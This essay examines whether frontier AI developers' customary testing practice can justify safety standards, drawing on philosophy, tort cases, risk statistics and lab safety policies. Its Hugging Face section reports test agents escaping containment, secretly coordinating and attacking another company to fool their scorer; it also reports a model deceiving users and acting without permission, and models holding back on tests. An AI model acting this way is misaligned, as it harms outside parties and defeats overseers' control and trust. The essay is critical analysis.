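Greenblatt also worries about how safety cases affect people's reasoning. Researchers may spend their time designing tests that would support a safety case if the results were good, even though nobody would act on bad results. When a company is likely to go ahead anyway, he thinks an ordinary risk analysis is often more useful. This is a serious objection to asking only for successful safety cases. A company could reduce the problem by publishing its failed cases, including the claims it could not support, so that its board and the public know what risk it has decided to take.

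### Mutual adjustment

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had a more ambitious reason for thinking that practice can justify rules. In the 1950s, he argued that the rules of logic are valid because they agree with the inferences people actually make and accept. People drop a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he called the circle virtuous. John Rawls later applied the idea to justice and called the resulting agreement "reflective equilibrium".

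Reviewers could work in a similar way, though Goodman was not writing about safety. They might begin with a rule that developers must test every model for biological weapons knowledge, find that it covers a small model that only transcribes speech, and amend the rule. After enough adjustments, the rules would agree with the reviewers' judgments about which releases to accept. On Goodman's view, there would be no further justification to look for.

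Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, reply that this would justify common fallacies. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up, and they endorse the principle when someone states it. Henry Coppée, a former philosophy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, even taught it in a logic textbook of 1874.

Another of their examples is closer to safety testing. They give the following figures, of the kind that psychologists have shown to experimental subjects:

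| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

Although 87.5% of patients recovered in the treated and untreated groups alike, many people conclude that the treatment works because so many treated patients recovered. They often accept the rule behind this mistake too, so their rule and their practice agree perfectly. A developer could reason in the same way if it ran a set of tests on every model, saw no catastrophe, and credited the tests.

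A defender of Goodman might answer that people abandon such fallacies once someone explains the error. Stich and Nisbett agree that this often happens, but point out that a persuasive speaker can also talk people into a fallacy. They got a few people to doubt their correct beliefs about coin tosses by arguing that a fair coin must make up for a long run of heads with extra tails.

Another answer is to count only the practice of experts. Stich and Nisbett think this comes closer, but it oddly implies that anyone who says the experts are wrong about a rule is contradicting himself. They conclude that people who call a rule justified mean that it agrees with the considered practice of whichever group they think appropriate. For AI, this only shifts the argument to which group is appropriate. A developer might choose other developers, while a critic might choose aircraft engineers or computer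 security researchers, and the developers' practice cannot settle which of them has chosen correctly.

Rawls's version would be particularly awkward for developers. He started from "considered judgements", which people make in conditions that favour good judgement, and excluded judgements people make when they stand to gain from the answer. A company's decision to release its own product is an obvious example of a judgement he would exclude.

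Norman Daniels developed a wider form of the method, in which judgements and principles must agree with each other and also, as Baumberger and Brun put it, have the support of background theories. Suppose all developers treat twenty failed attempts at a task as proof that a model cannot do it. Their rule and practice agree, so the narrow method gives no reason to change either. But statistical theory implies that a model which succeeds one time in ten will fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, and it would probably succeed for a user who kept trying. Under the wider method, the developers would have to change their rule.

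Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, also objects to the wider form. He points out that a person could bring an absurd rule into agreement with equally absurd theories, and that plenty of people are deeply attached to outlandish theories. The objection is fair if justification is supposed to consist only of agreement. Daniels's version is easier to defend as a working method for reviewers, because they can check the statistics separately. But then the statistics justify the change of rule, and the developers' acceptance adds little.

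Goodman also had a reason to accept the circle, because nobody can check the basic rules of inference without using them. Reviewers of AI models lack this reason, because people can check a test for dangerous capabilities with logic, statistics and experiments that do not depend on the developers' habits.

### Methods as means to an end

Stich suggests judging ways of reasoning by things people value for other reasons, such as true beliefs or the ability to predict and control nature. The philosopher Larry Laudan took a similar approach to scientific method in the 1980s. He treated a rule of method as advice on how to reach a goal, and held that the advice is good if following it has served the goal more reliably than following the alternatives.

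In a "blind" drug trial, researchers hide from patients, and often from doctors, who is getting the drug, because they learned that people's expectations affect the results. The rule that trials should be blind would be a good one even if most researchers ignored it, since blinding helps them find out whether drugs work.

Developers' practice would best justify a standard if they could show that their tests had prevented harm better than the available alternatives. Reviewers would then have a strong reason to require those tests. But developers would need a record of outcomes to show this, and whether they have one is a separate and difficult question.

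Anyone who justifies a standard by pointing to developers' practice would also need to be clear about the practice's goal. A testing routine may survive inside a company because it fits the launch schedule and helps the company avoid bad publicity. The routine would then be successful, but its success would be little evidence of how well it protects anyone outside the company.

Some of the smaller goals are easier to check. For example, a developer can try fine-tuning and ordinary prompting on the same model to see whether fine-tuning brings out abilities that prompting misses. If it does, a reviewer has a reason to prefer fine-tuning that doesn't depend on how many companies use it. Tests like this could justify including individual parts of developers' practice in a standard, even while it remained uncertain whether all the parts together were enough.

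### Custom in the courts

For more than a century, defendants have argued in court that they only followed the usual practice of their trade. In February 1899, a brakeman named Behymer climbed onto ice-covered railway cars in Big Sandy, Texas, to release the brakes. The train moved off and stopped suddenly, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railway argued that its liability should depend on whether it had handled the train in the usual way.

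The Supreme Court refused to let common practice set the standard in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*. Holmes (1903) wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. Freight trains normally jerk and bump, he added, but a jury could still find that the crew should have stopped gently when it knew a man was standing on ice. By the same reasoning, a routine that was sensible for a chatbot may be careless for a model that can operate a computer by itself, even if every company still uses it.

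The more famous decision is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The masters of other tows had received a weather forecast and taken shelter. The masters of these two tugs did not receive it, because the only radios on board were their own and were not working. The court held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner partly liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what the law requires.

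Hand found that there was no custom on radios. One company supplied its tugs with them and the others left the matter to their crews. People are therefore mistaken when they cite the case, as they often do, as one in which the tugs followed custom and lost anyway. Hand's famous remark about lagging trades also went further than he needed. He had independent reasons for requiring a radio. It was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave slow tugs with a long line of barges protection they could get in no other way.

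AI developers' practice is also mixed in at least one important respect. Five of the twelve policies that METR compared do not commit to bringing out a model's full capability in tests. By Hand's reasoning, the five companies could not excuse themselves by pointing to one another. But their critics would still have to show, as Hand did, that the precaution is affordable and works.

Judges have applied the Second Circuit's reasoning with some caution. In a 1996 boat-building case, another federal appeals court warned against concluding without good reason that a whole trade has lagged. According to the legal database vLex, an Ohio court had gone further in 1972, saying that judges will override custom only when later technology makes the custom look negligent. Even on that narrow reading, developers would have to keep up with better ways of testing models.

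### Whether developers are like doctors

Medicine is the main exception. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient who was given neither a relaxant drug nor physical restraint broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. Doctors disagreed about whether these precautions were wise. The hospital won after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

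The House of Lords narrowed the rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a young child who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. The health authority won, but the Lords said that expert opinion must have a logical basis and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. A court can reject an accepted practice that fails this test, though the Lords expected this to be rare. American courts have also usually deferred to doctors. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although standard practice did not call for routine tests on people under 40.

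AI developers resemble doctors in that judges and officials may not understand their work well enough to second-guess it. The comparison is otherwise poor. Doctors have years of common training, a licence they can lose, and a duty to the patient that their employer cannot cancel. Much of their practice also rests on clinical trials and on seeing whether their patients recover or decline. Frontier developers have no licence to lose and little comparable evidence about catastrophic risks.

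There are also far more doctors than frontier developers. A court judging a doctor can hear from specialists with no stake in the defendant's hospital. When only a dozen companies have published safety policies, the relevant body of opinion may consist of the defendant and its competitors. Under *Bolam*, a doctor also needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion, even if most doctors disagree. If the same rule applied to AI, two companies with very different thresholds for biological weapons might both meet the standard.

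Doctors also treat people who are already ill and who can usually refuse. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the important risks of a treatment, and that medical custom does not decide which risks those are. So even in medicine, professional custom no longer settles which risks a patient should accept. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no comparable relationship with its developer, and no one has asked them whether they accept the risk.

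Developers who wanted the protection of the medical exception would also have to meet the test in *Bolitho*, by showing that their practice has a logical basis and that someone has weighed its risks and benefits. To show this, they would have to write down much of what belongs in a safety case.

### Practice as a starting point

Developers' practice can still help someone writing a standard. Companies have tried more tests and safeguards on frontier models than anyone else, so their methods are the natural ones to consider. Karnofsky says one original purpose of safety frameworks was to test rules that governments might later adopt.

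Practice is also good evidence of what is possible. Now that OpenAI has built Control Room, other large developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could stop a research job within seconds. The fact that no company takes a precaution is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because it may be feasible but unprofitable.

Practice can also provide a minimum. Karnofsky hoped that governments willing to act would treat the companies' voluntary measures as a "floor" for regulation. A developer that does less than its competitors should at least have to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as a narrower product or a better method, so falling below the minimum doesn't prove carelessness.

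A minimum of this kind is dependable only if someone other than the developers writes it down. If the minimum is whatever most companies currently do, they can lower it without agreeing to, as each relaxes its safeguards because another has. A company that meets a fixed minimum still has to explain why its tests would catch a dangerous model, because its competitors may be relying on the same tests without knowing why they would work.

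## What a record of past releases can show

A developer can defend its tests by pointing out that it ran the same tests on earlier models, released those models, and saw no catastrophe. This defense judges the tests by their results, which is how Laudan thought people should judge methods. But to justify its next release from this record, the developer must infer that the risk so far has been low and that the public accepts a risk it has lived with.

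In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much danger society would tolerate from a new technology such as nuclear power. He assumed that people accept the risks they live with, and that society had already found a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, which an analyst could infer from the statistics. After comparing death rates with estimated benefits for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, he concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones they don't.

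Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1981) criticised this reasoning in *Acceptable Risk*. Accident statistics show what people put up with, given what they knew and what alternatives they had. A worker who handled asbestos in 1950, for instance, did not approve of a risk nobody had told him about. The method also favours existing arrangements, fair or not. And people choose between options that all carry some risk. Someone who drives to work has accepted driving as the best way to get there, and may still think cars should be much safer.

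Neither work is about AI, but the objections apply to it. People who signed up for a chatbot in 2023 accepted a useful product, usually without knowing how its maker had tested it. People who never used one did not accept anything. Starr could also estimate risk from recorded deaths, while a developer that has had no catastrophes has to estimate the risk of one without any to count.

### What thirty quiet releases prove

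Suppose a developer has released thirty comparable models without a catastrophe. If every release had the same chance p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of thirty quiet releases in a row would be (1 − p)^30. The highest risk that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A developer that ran nearly a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe every time would still get through thirty releases one time in twenty. The 9.5% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true risk may be far lower. But even a risk of 2.3% per release would produce the same record about half the time. Longer records lower the limit slowly:

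| Comparable releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A developer would need almost 3,000 quiet releases to support Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% from the record alone. Thirty quiet releases do little to help a reviewer choose even between two plausible figures. The chance of seeing thirty in a row is 97% if the risk is 0.1% per release, and 74% if it is 1%. A reviewer who initially thought the two figures equally likely should then be only 57% confident in the lower one. Any further confidence has to come from knowledge of the models and their safeguards.

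The releases are not comparable either, because models have become more capable. An early model that could not write a working cyberattack would not have caused a catastrophe that way whatever its safeguards, so releasing it without incident did not test them. If only the last three of the thirty models could have done serious harm, the relevant record contains three releases and the limit is 63%.

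Some of those trials are also unfinished. A model released last month has had little time to cause harm, and if the developer has published its weights, people can keep finding uses for it for years. The record also cannot include human extinction, the worst outcome that safety cases consider, however high the risk was, because nobody would have survived to consult it.

### Comparing a model with the one before it

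A developer can make a better argument by claiming less. It can argue that its new model differs only slightly from the last one, so the risk, whatever it was, cannot have changed much. This is often sensible, and it avoids a full assessment of each minor update.

Small increases in risk compound when each model is compared only with the last. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after n steps can reach 1.1ⁿ times the original, or 2.6 times after ten steps and about 6.7 times after twenty. Nobody approves the total increase, because each reviewer approves only a 10% rise, which for a rare catastrophe is far too small for any test to detect. At one release every two months, the pace that thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) mentions, twenty steps take a little over three years. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference would prevent this if tests could measure the difference.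 A reviewer who allowed a 10% rise would then reject the model after two steps, because it would be 21% riskier than the reference.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains a comparison of this kind. For a given risk, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
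- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, such as in architecture or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The developer then does not have to let independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk. If the comparison covers every risk, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

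The code limits drift fairly well. A reference model must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. On a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment therefore cannot become the reference for the next model. The code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability, but they measure these from the reference model, which keeps the increases from accumulating.

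The exemption's weak point is its treatment of older models. To use one as a reference, a developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable, but nobody needs to have shown that the risk is acceptable. A record of sale without evident trouble substitutes for an assessment, which is close to Starr's inference. This weakness has limited effect because a new frontier model will usually outscore anything released before July 2025 and so fail the benchmark condition. The exemption mainly helps smaller models and minor updates.

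OpenAI's option to adjust its requirements after a competitor's less careful release involves a different comparison, between companies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. OpenAI must also assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

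These conditions would make it hard for OpenAI to lower its safeguards quietly. But if several developers had the same clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and lower them again whenever that developer did. Each change might pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the overall risk, because the competitor would already have created most of the added risk. OpenAI is stricter when it decides whether a model is dangerous in the first place, because the 2021 baseline in its biological weapons threshold does not change however many dangerous models other companies release.

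### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI explains. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions if a rogue state or similar actor was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. By early 2026 the promise was becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It replaced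 the policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. For the same models, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its development work, test the models' alignment and publish reports on risk. The company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced.

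The promise to pause survives in a narrower form. It applies to "highly capable" models, for now meaning those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. What Anthropic will do depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
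| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in it. In April it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it already had that freedom, and the statement does not require it to pause.

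Anthropic's promise to pause has become much more conditional. Pausing used to be the rule, with a possible exception if other developers were reckless. The promise now applies only in certain competitive situations. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive, which is right about the size of the change but overlooks the old exception. Anthropic still says it "will delay" in two of the situations, so thezvi overstates the change in saying that nothing in the new policy is a commitment. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is in one of those two situations, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

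Anthropic's new policy relies less on fixed lists of safeguards and more on arguments for safety, which brings it closer to the safety-case method. thezvi objects that the policy doesn't require anyone to accept the argument before a release, and that a company can always produce a safety case that it finds convincing. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the report.

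### The argument from marginal risk

One Anthropic executive defended the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This argument draws on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose.

Suppose four companies sell models that give a novice the same help with a weapon, and the chance that someone uses such help to cause a catastrophe in the next year is 5%. If a fifth company releases a similar model, the chance rises to 5.2%. Holding back would avoid only that 0.2-percentage-point increase, because most people looking for help would find it elsewhere. The company would also give up whatever good the model could do, including any safety research that depends on having a frontier model.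 Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe.

This is a serious argument about what one company should do, but the other four companies can make it too. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Those five figures add up to one percentage point, and no company has accounted for the other 4.2. The baseline also moves, because a sixth company would include the fifth model in it. A regulator that judged each release only by its marginal risk could approve all of them without considering whether a 5.2% risk was too high.

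The argument is weaker still for accidents. An attacker who cannot use one company's model may switch to another's, so withholding a single model may change little. But if a company's agents escape from a test and damage somebody's computers, a rival's agents would not have caused that damage instead. The risks of separate accidents mostly add up, so a company that holds back removes all of the risk it would have added.

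Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. When Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding despite high industry-wide risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Readers should then be able to see the total risk as well as Anthropic's share of it. But the policy sets no limit on total risk above which Anthropic may not proceed.

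### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also lower their standards without deciding to. The best-known study of how this happens is about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which was sealed with rubber rings. Engineers had first found a damaged ring in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight, although the design allowed for no damage. They investigated and concluded that the seal had enough margin, and flights continued. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers judged that acceptable too, partly because the earlier flights had returned safely.

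The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that people mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, and that each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. By 1986 they saw a kind of damage as normal that would have alarmed them in 1981. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the launch schedule.

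All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, a record consistent at 95% confidence with a risk of up to 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around one in 100 and managers at around one in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. NASA could not have determined from the record of safe returns which estimate was right, but it could have learned something about the risk from the damaged rings.

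AI developers have already relaxed rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, and in one area the tests were not explicitly designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and revised the policy to note that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

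Each change is easy to defend. Three days hardly matter, and Anthropic said the shorter interval led to rushed work. But Vaughan described this same sequence, in which a company fails to meet a rule, sees no harm and loosens the rule. Anthropic did publish the shortfalls, so outsiders could notice the pattern and object.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents which OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about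 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

The breach involved more than one failure in OpenAI's practice. The agents lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its released products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

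OpenAI also had warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first attempt to get around the restrictions to 8 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and at about that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, the security team closed the routes it knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

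Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" may fit this case better than her other idea, normalisation of deviance, although the advice of 27 June does look like the latter. Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's divisions keep people from seeing the whole of a problem, even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating or how much that mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

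Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A record of past releases would leave all of this out, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The breach was also not a catastrophe, so a record of catastrophes alone would count July 2026 as another month in which OpenAI's practice worked. A useful record would cover training and testing as well as release, and would include near misses, which the EU code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code requires developers to report patterns in near misses when they investigate a serious incident. Near misses are much more common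 than catastrophes (OpenAI had several in May and June), so reviewers would have cases to count much sooner.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published reports of misaligned behaviour by its models, as Zvi notes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee their agents would stay inside a test environment, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

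### Pauses and a shelved release

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It moved staff to security and alignment work. It also began requiring its monitors to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, whenever the model used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI gave up time and money to take these measures, so they are better evidence that it can correct mistakes than a promise would be.

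Most of the evidence that the corrections worked, however, comes from OpenAI. The company's agreement with the outside researchers excluded its investigation process and its plans for preventing another incident, so they could confirm what the agents did but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

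In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models. The incident is evidence of failure, since the new controls had a gap two months after the breach, but also of correction, since this time OpenAI stopped over something much smaller. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Zvi quotes, thinks OpenAI still has its priorities backwards because it assumes that training must go ahead and tries to minimize incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems.

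OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's own tests found these faults before release and the company acted on them, which is the best evidence from 2026 that developers' practice can work.

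It is still only one case, and it cannot show how many faults the same tests miss. OpenAI's head of safety systems described the problem as a regression from the previous model, so the model was judged at least partly against GPT-6 Astra. A successor that was just as deceptive as GPT-6 Astra would not have regressed. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since a model that misleads its users is a poor product. Altman attributed the decision to the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Reviewers would learn more from seeing OpenAI shelve a model that its customers wanted and that endangered only other people.

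The decision is also relevant to the argument from marginal risk, which usually assumes that a company's choices don't change what its competitors do. Zvi suggested that Anthropic, which he thought had the strongest model at the time, could respond by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. If companies do hold back when a competitor does, one company's decision to hold back reduces the total risk by more than its own share.

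Some people in the industry draw a more favourable lesson from the record. OpenAI has long favoured "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step and learning from what happens. Miles Brundage, a former employee, now regrets helping to spread the idea. He accepts that some lessons come only from experience, but objects to companies shipping products with flaws they already know about, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the approach had been a massive success. He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to scale AI much further, people will have learned this thanks to iterative deployment.

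That may be a good reason to have released the earlier models, but not to release the next one in the same way. By roon's account, the lesson might be to stop. The argument also assumes that each warning will be mild enough to learn from. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

The exchange began when David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports on twelve major launches. He wrote that AI companies needed to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with the core of his criticism. He said that organisational practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough, a year later, to prevent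 serious incidents. The practices may have worked in 2025, or the models may not yet have been capable enough to expose the practices' faults. The absence of serious incidents from OpenAI's releases that year would fit either explanation.

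## Criteria for evidence and argument that do not depend on practice

A reviewer can ask whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion, regardless of what developers usually do or how well it has gone so far. If a safe model and a dangerous one would get the same result on a test, passing it is no evidence of safety, even if every company uses the test.

Engineers and philosophers have worked out several requirements that do not depend on developers' practice, mostly without frontier AI in mind. These requirements concern the hazards a safety case covers, the steps in its reasoning, the quality and scoring of its tests, the search for objections, and the conditions for reopening the case.

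### Covering the hazards

A safety case can only show that a system is safe from the dangers it covers. If a developer proves that its model cannot help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, it has not shown whether the model can manipulate voters. The claims in a case should therefore trace back to a hazard analysis, and the developer should give reasons to think that the analysis missed nothing important. This holds whatever other developers do, because evidence about the listed hazards does not show that the list is complete.

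Buhl and colleagues followed developers' safety frameworks in choosing which risks to cover in their illustrative sketch of a safety case, but they did not claim that the result would be sufficient. A full case written this way would leave out any risk missing from the frameworks, and companies sometimes change which risks they list for reasons that have little to do with danger.

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, describes one such change. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and graded it on the same kind of scale. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, having decided that the framework was for severe harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and misuse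 investigations. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the framework OpenAI wrote to meet its new legal obligations. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. A reviewer who used OpenAI's list of hazards would have examined persuasion in early 2025, ignored it that summer, and taken it up again a year later.

Maynard compares documents from four companies and concludes that a risk tends to stay on a company's own list if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if managing it does not put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A company with limited staff may have to set priorities in a similar way. But a hazard that is hard to measure may still be large, and it exists whether or not managing it would put the company at a disadvantage. Low severity is a better reason to leave a risk out, provided that the developer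 narrows its claim to match. A developer that leaves out smaller harms can say that its model is safe from catastrophic misuse, but it can't call the model safe without qualification.

A developer cannot prove that its list of hazards is complete, but it can report who searched for hazards, what method they used, and whether people outside the company could add to the list.

### Stating each step

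The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a safety case needs an argument linking its evidence to its claim. The argument is the part developers most often leave out, because the link seems obvious to the people who ran the tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in the finished argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. Suppose a developer says its testing was sound because the scoring software worked, the staff followed the right procedure, and the model tested was the one it released. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby would add this as a "side claim", which needs its own evidence. If the developer doesn't have that evidence yet, it can insert a placeholder to mark the gap.

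A developer can make a weak inference deductively valid by adding the premise "if the model fails these tasks, it is safe". The premise may still be false, but stating it lets a reviewer see how much depends on it and ask the developer to defend it.

An argument that leaves out a step may still be correct, but reviewers can't check it. If the developer has the burden of proof, reviewers shouldn't give it credit for reasoning they can't see. This holds even if other companies leave out the same step, since reviewers can't see it in those cases either.

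### Tests that a dangerous model would fail

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Mayo was writing about scientific experiments and prefers not to assign probabilities to claims, but a simple calculation that does so shows why her principle matters for AI.

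Imagine 200 models, of which 100 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The developer's test passes 95% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones, so 95 safe models and 10 dangerous ones pass. A reviewer who knows only that a particular model passed should be about 90% confident that it is safe, since 95 of the 105 models that passed are safe. In general,

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous)]

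Now suppose that 70% of the dangerous models pass, either because they recognise the test and hold back or because the testers failed to bring out their abilities fully. The same 95 safe models pass, along with 70 dangerous ones, so a pass raises the reviewer's confidence that a model is safe only from 50% to about 58%.

| Share of dangerous models that pass | Confidence in safety after a pass | Confidence in safety after a failure |
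|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

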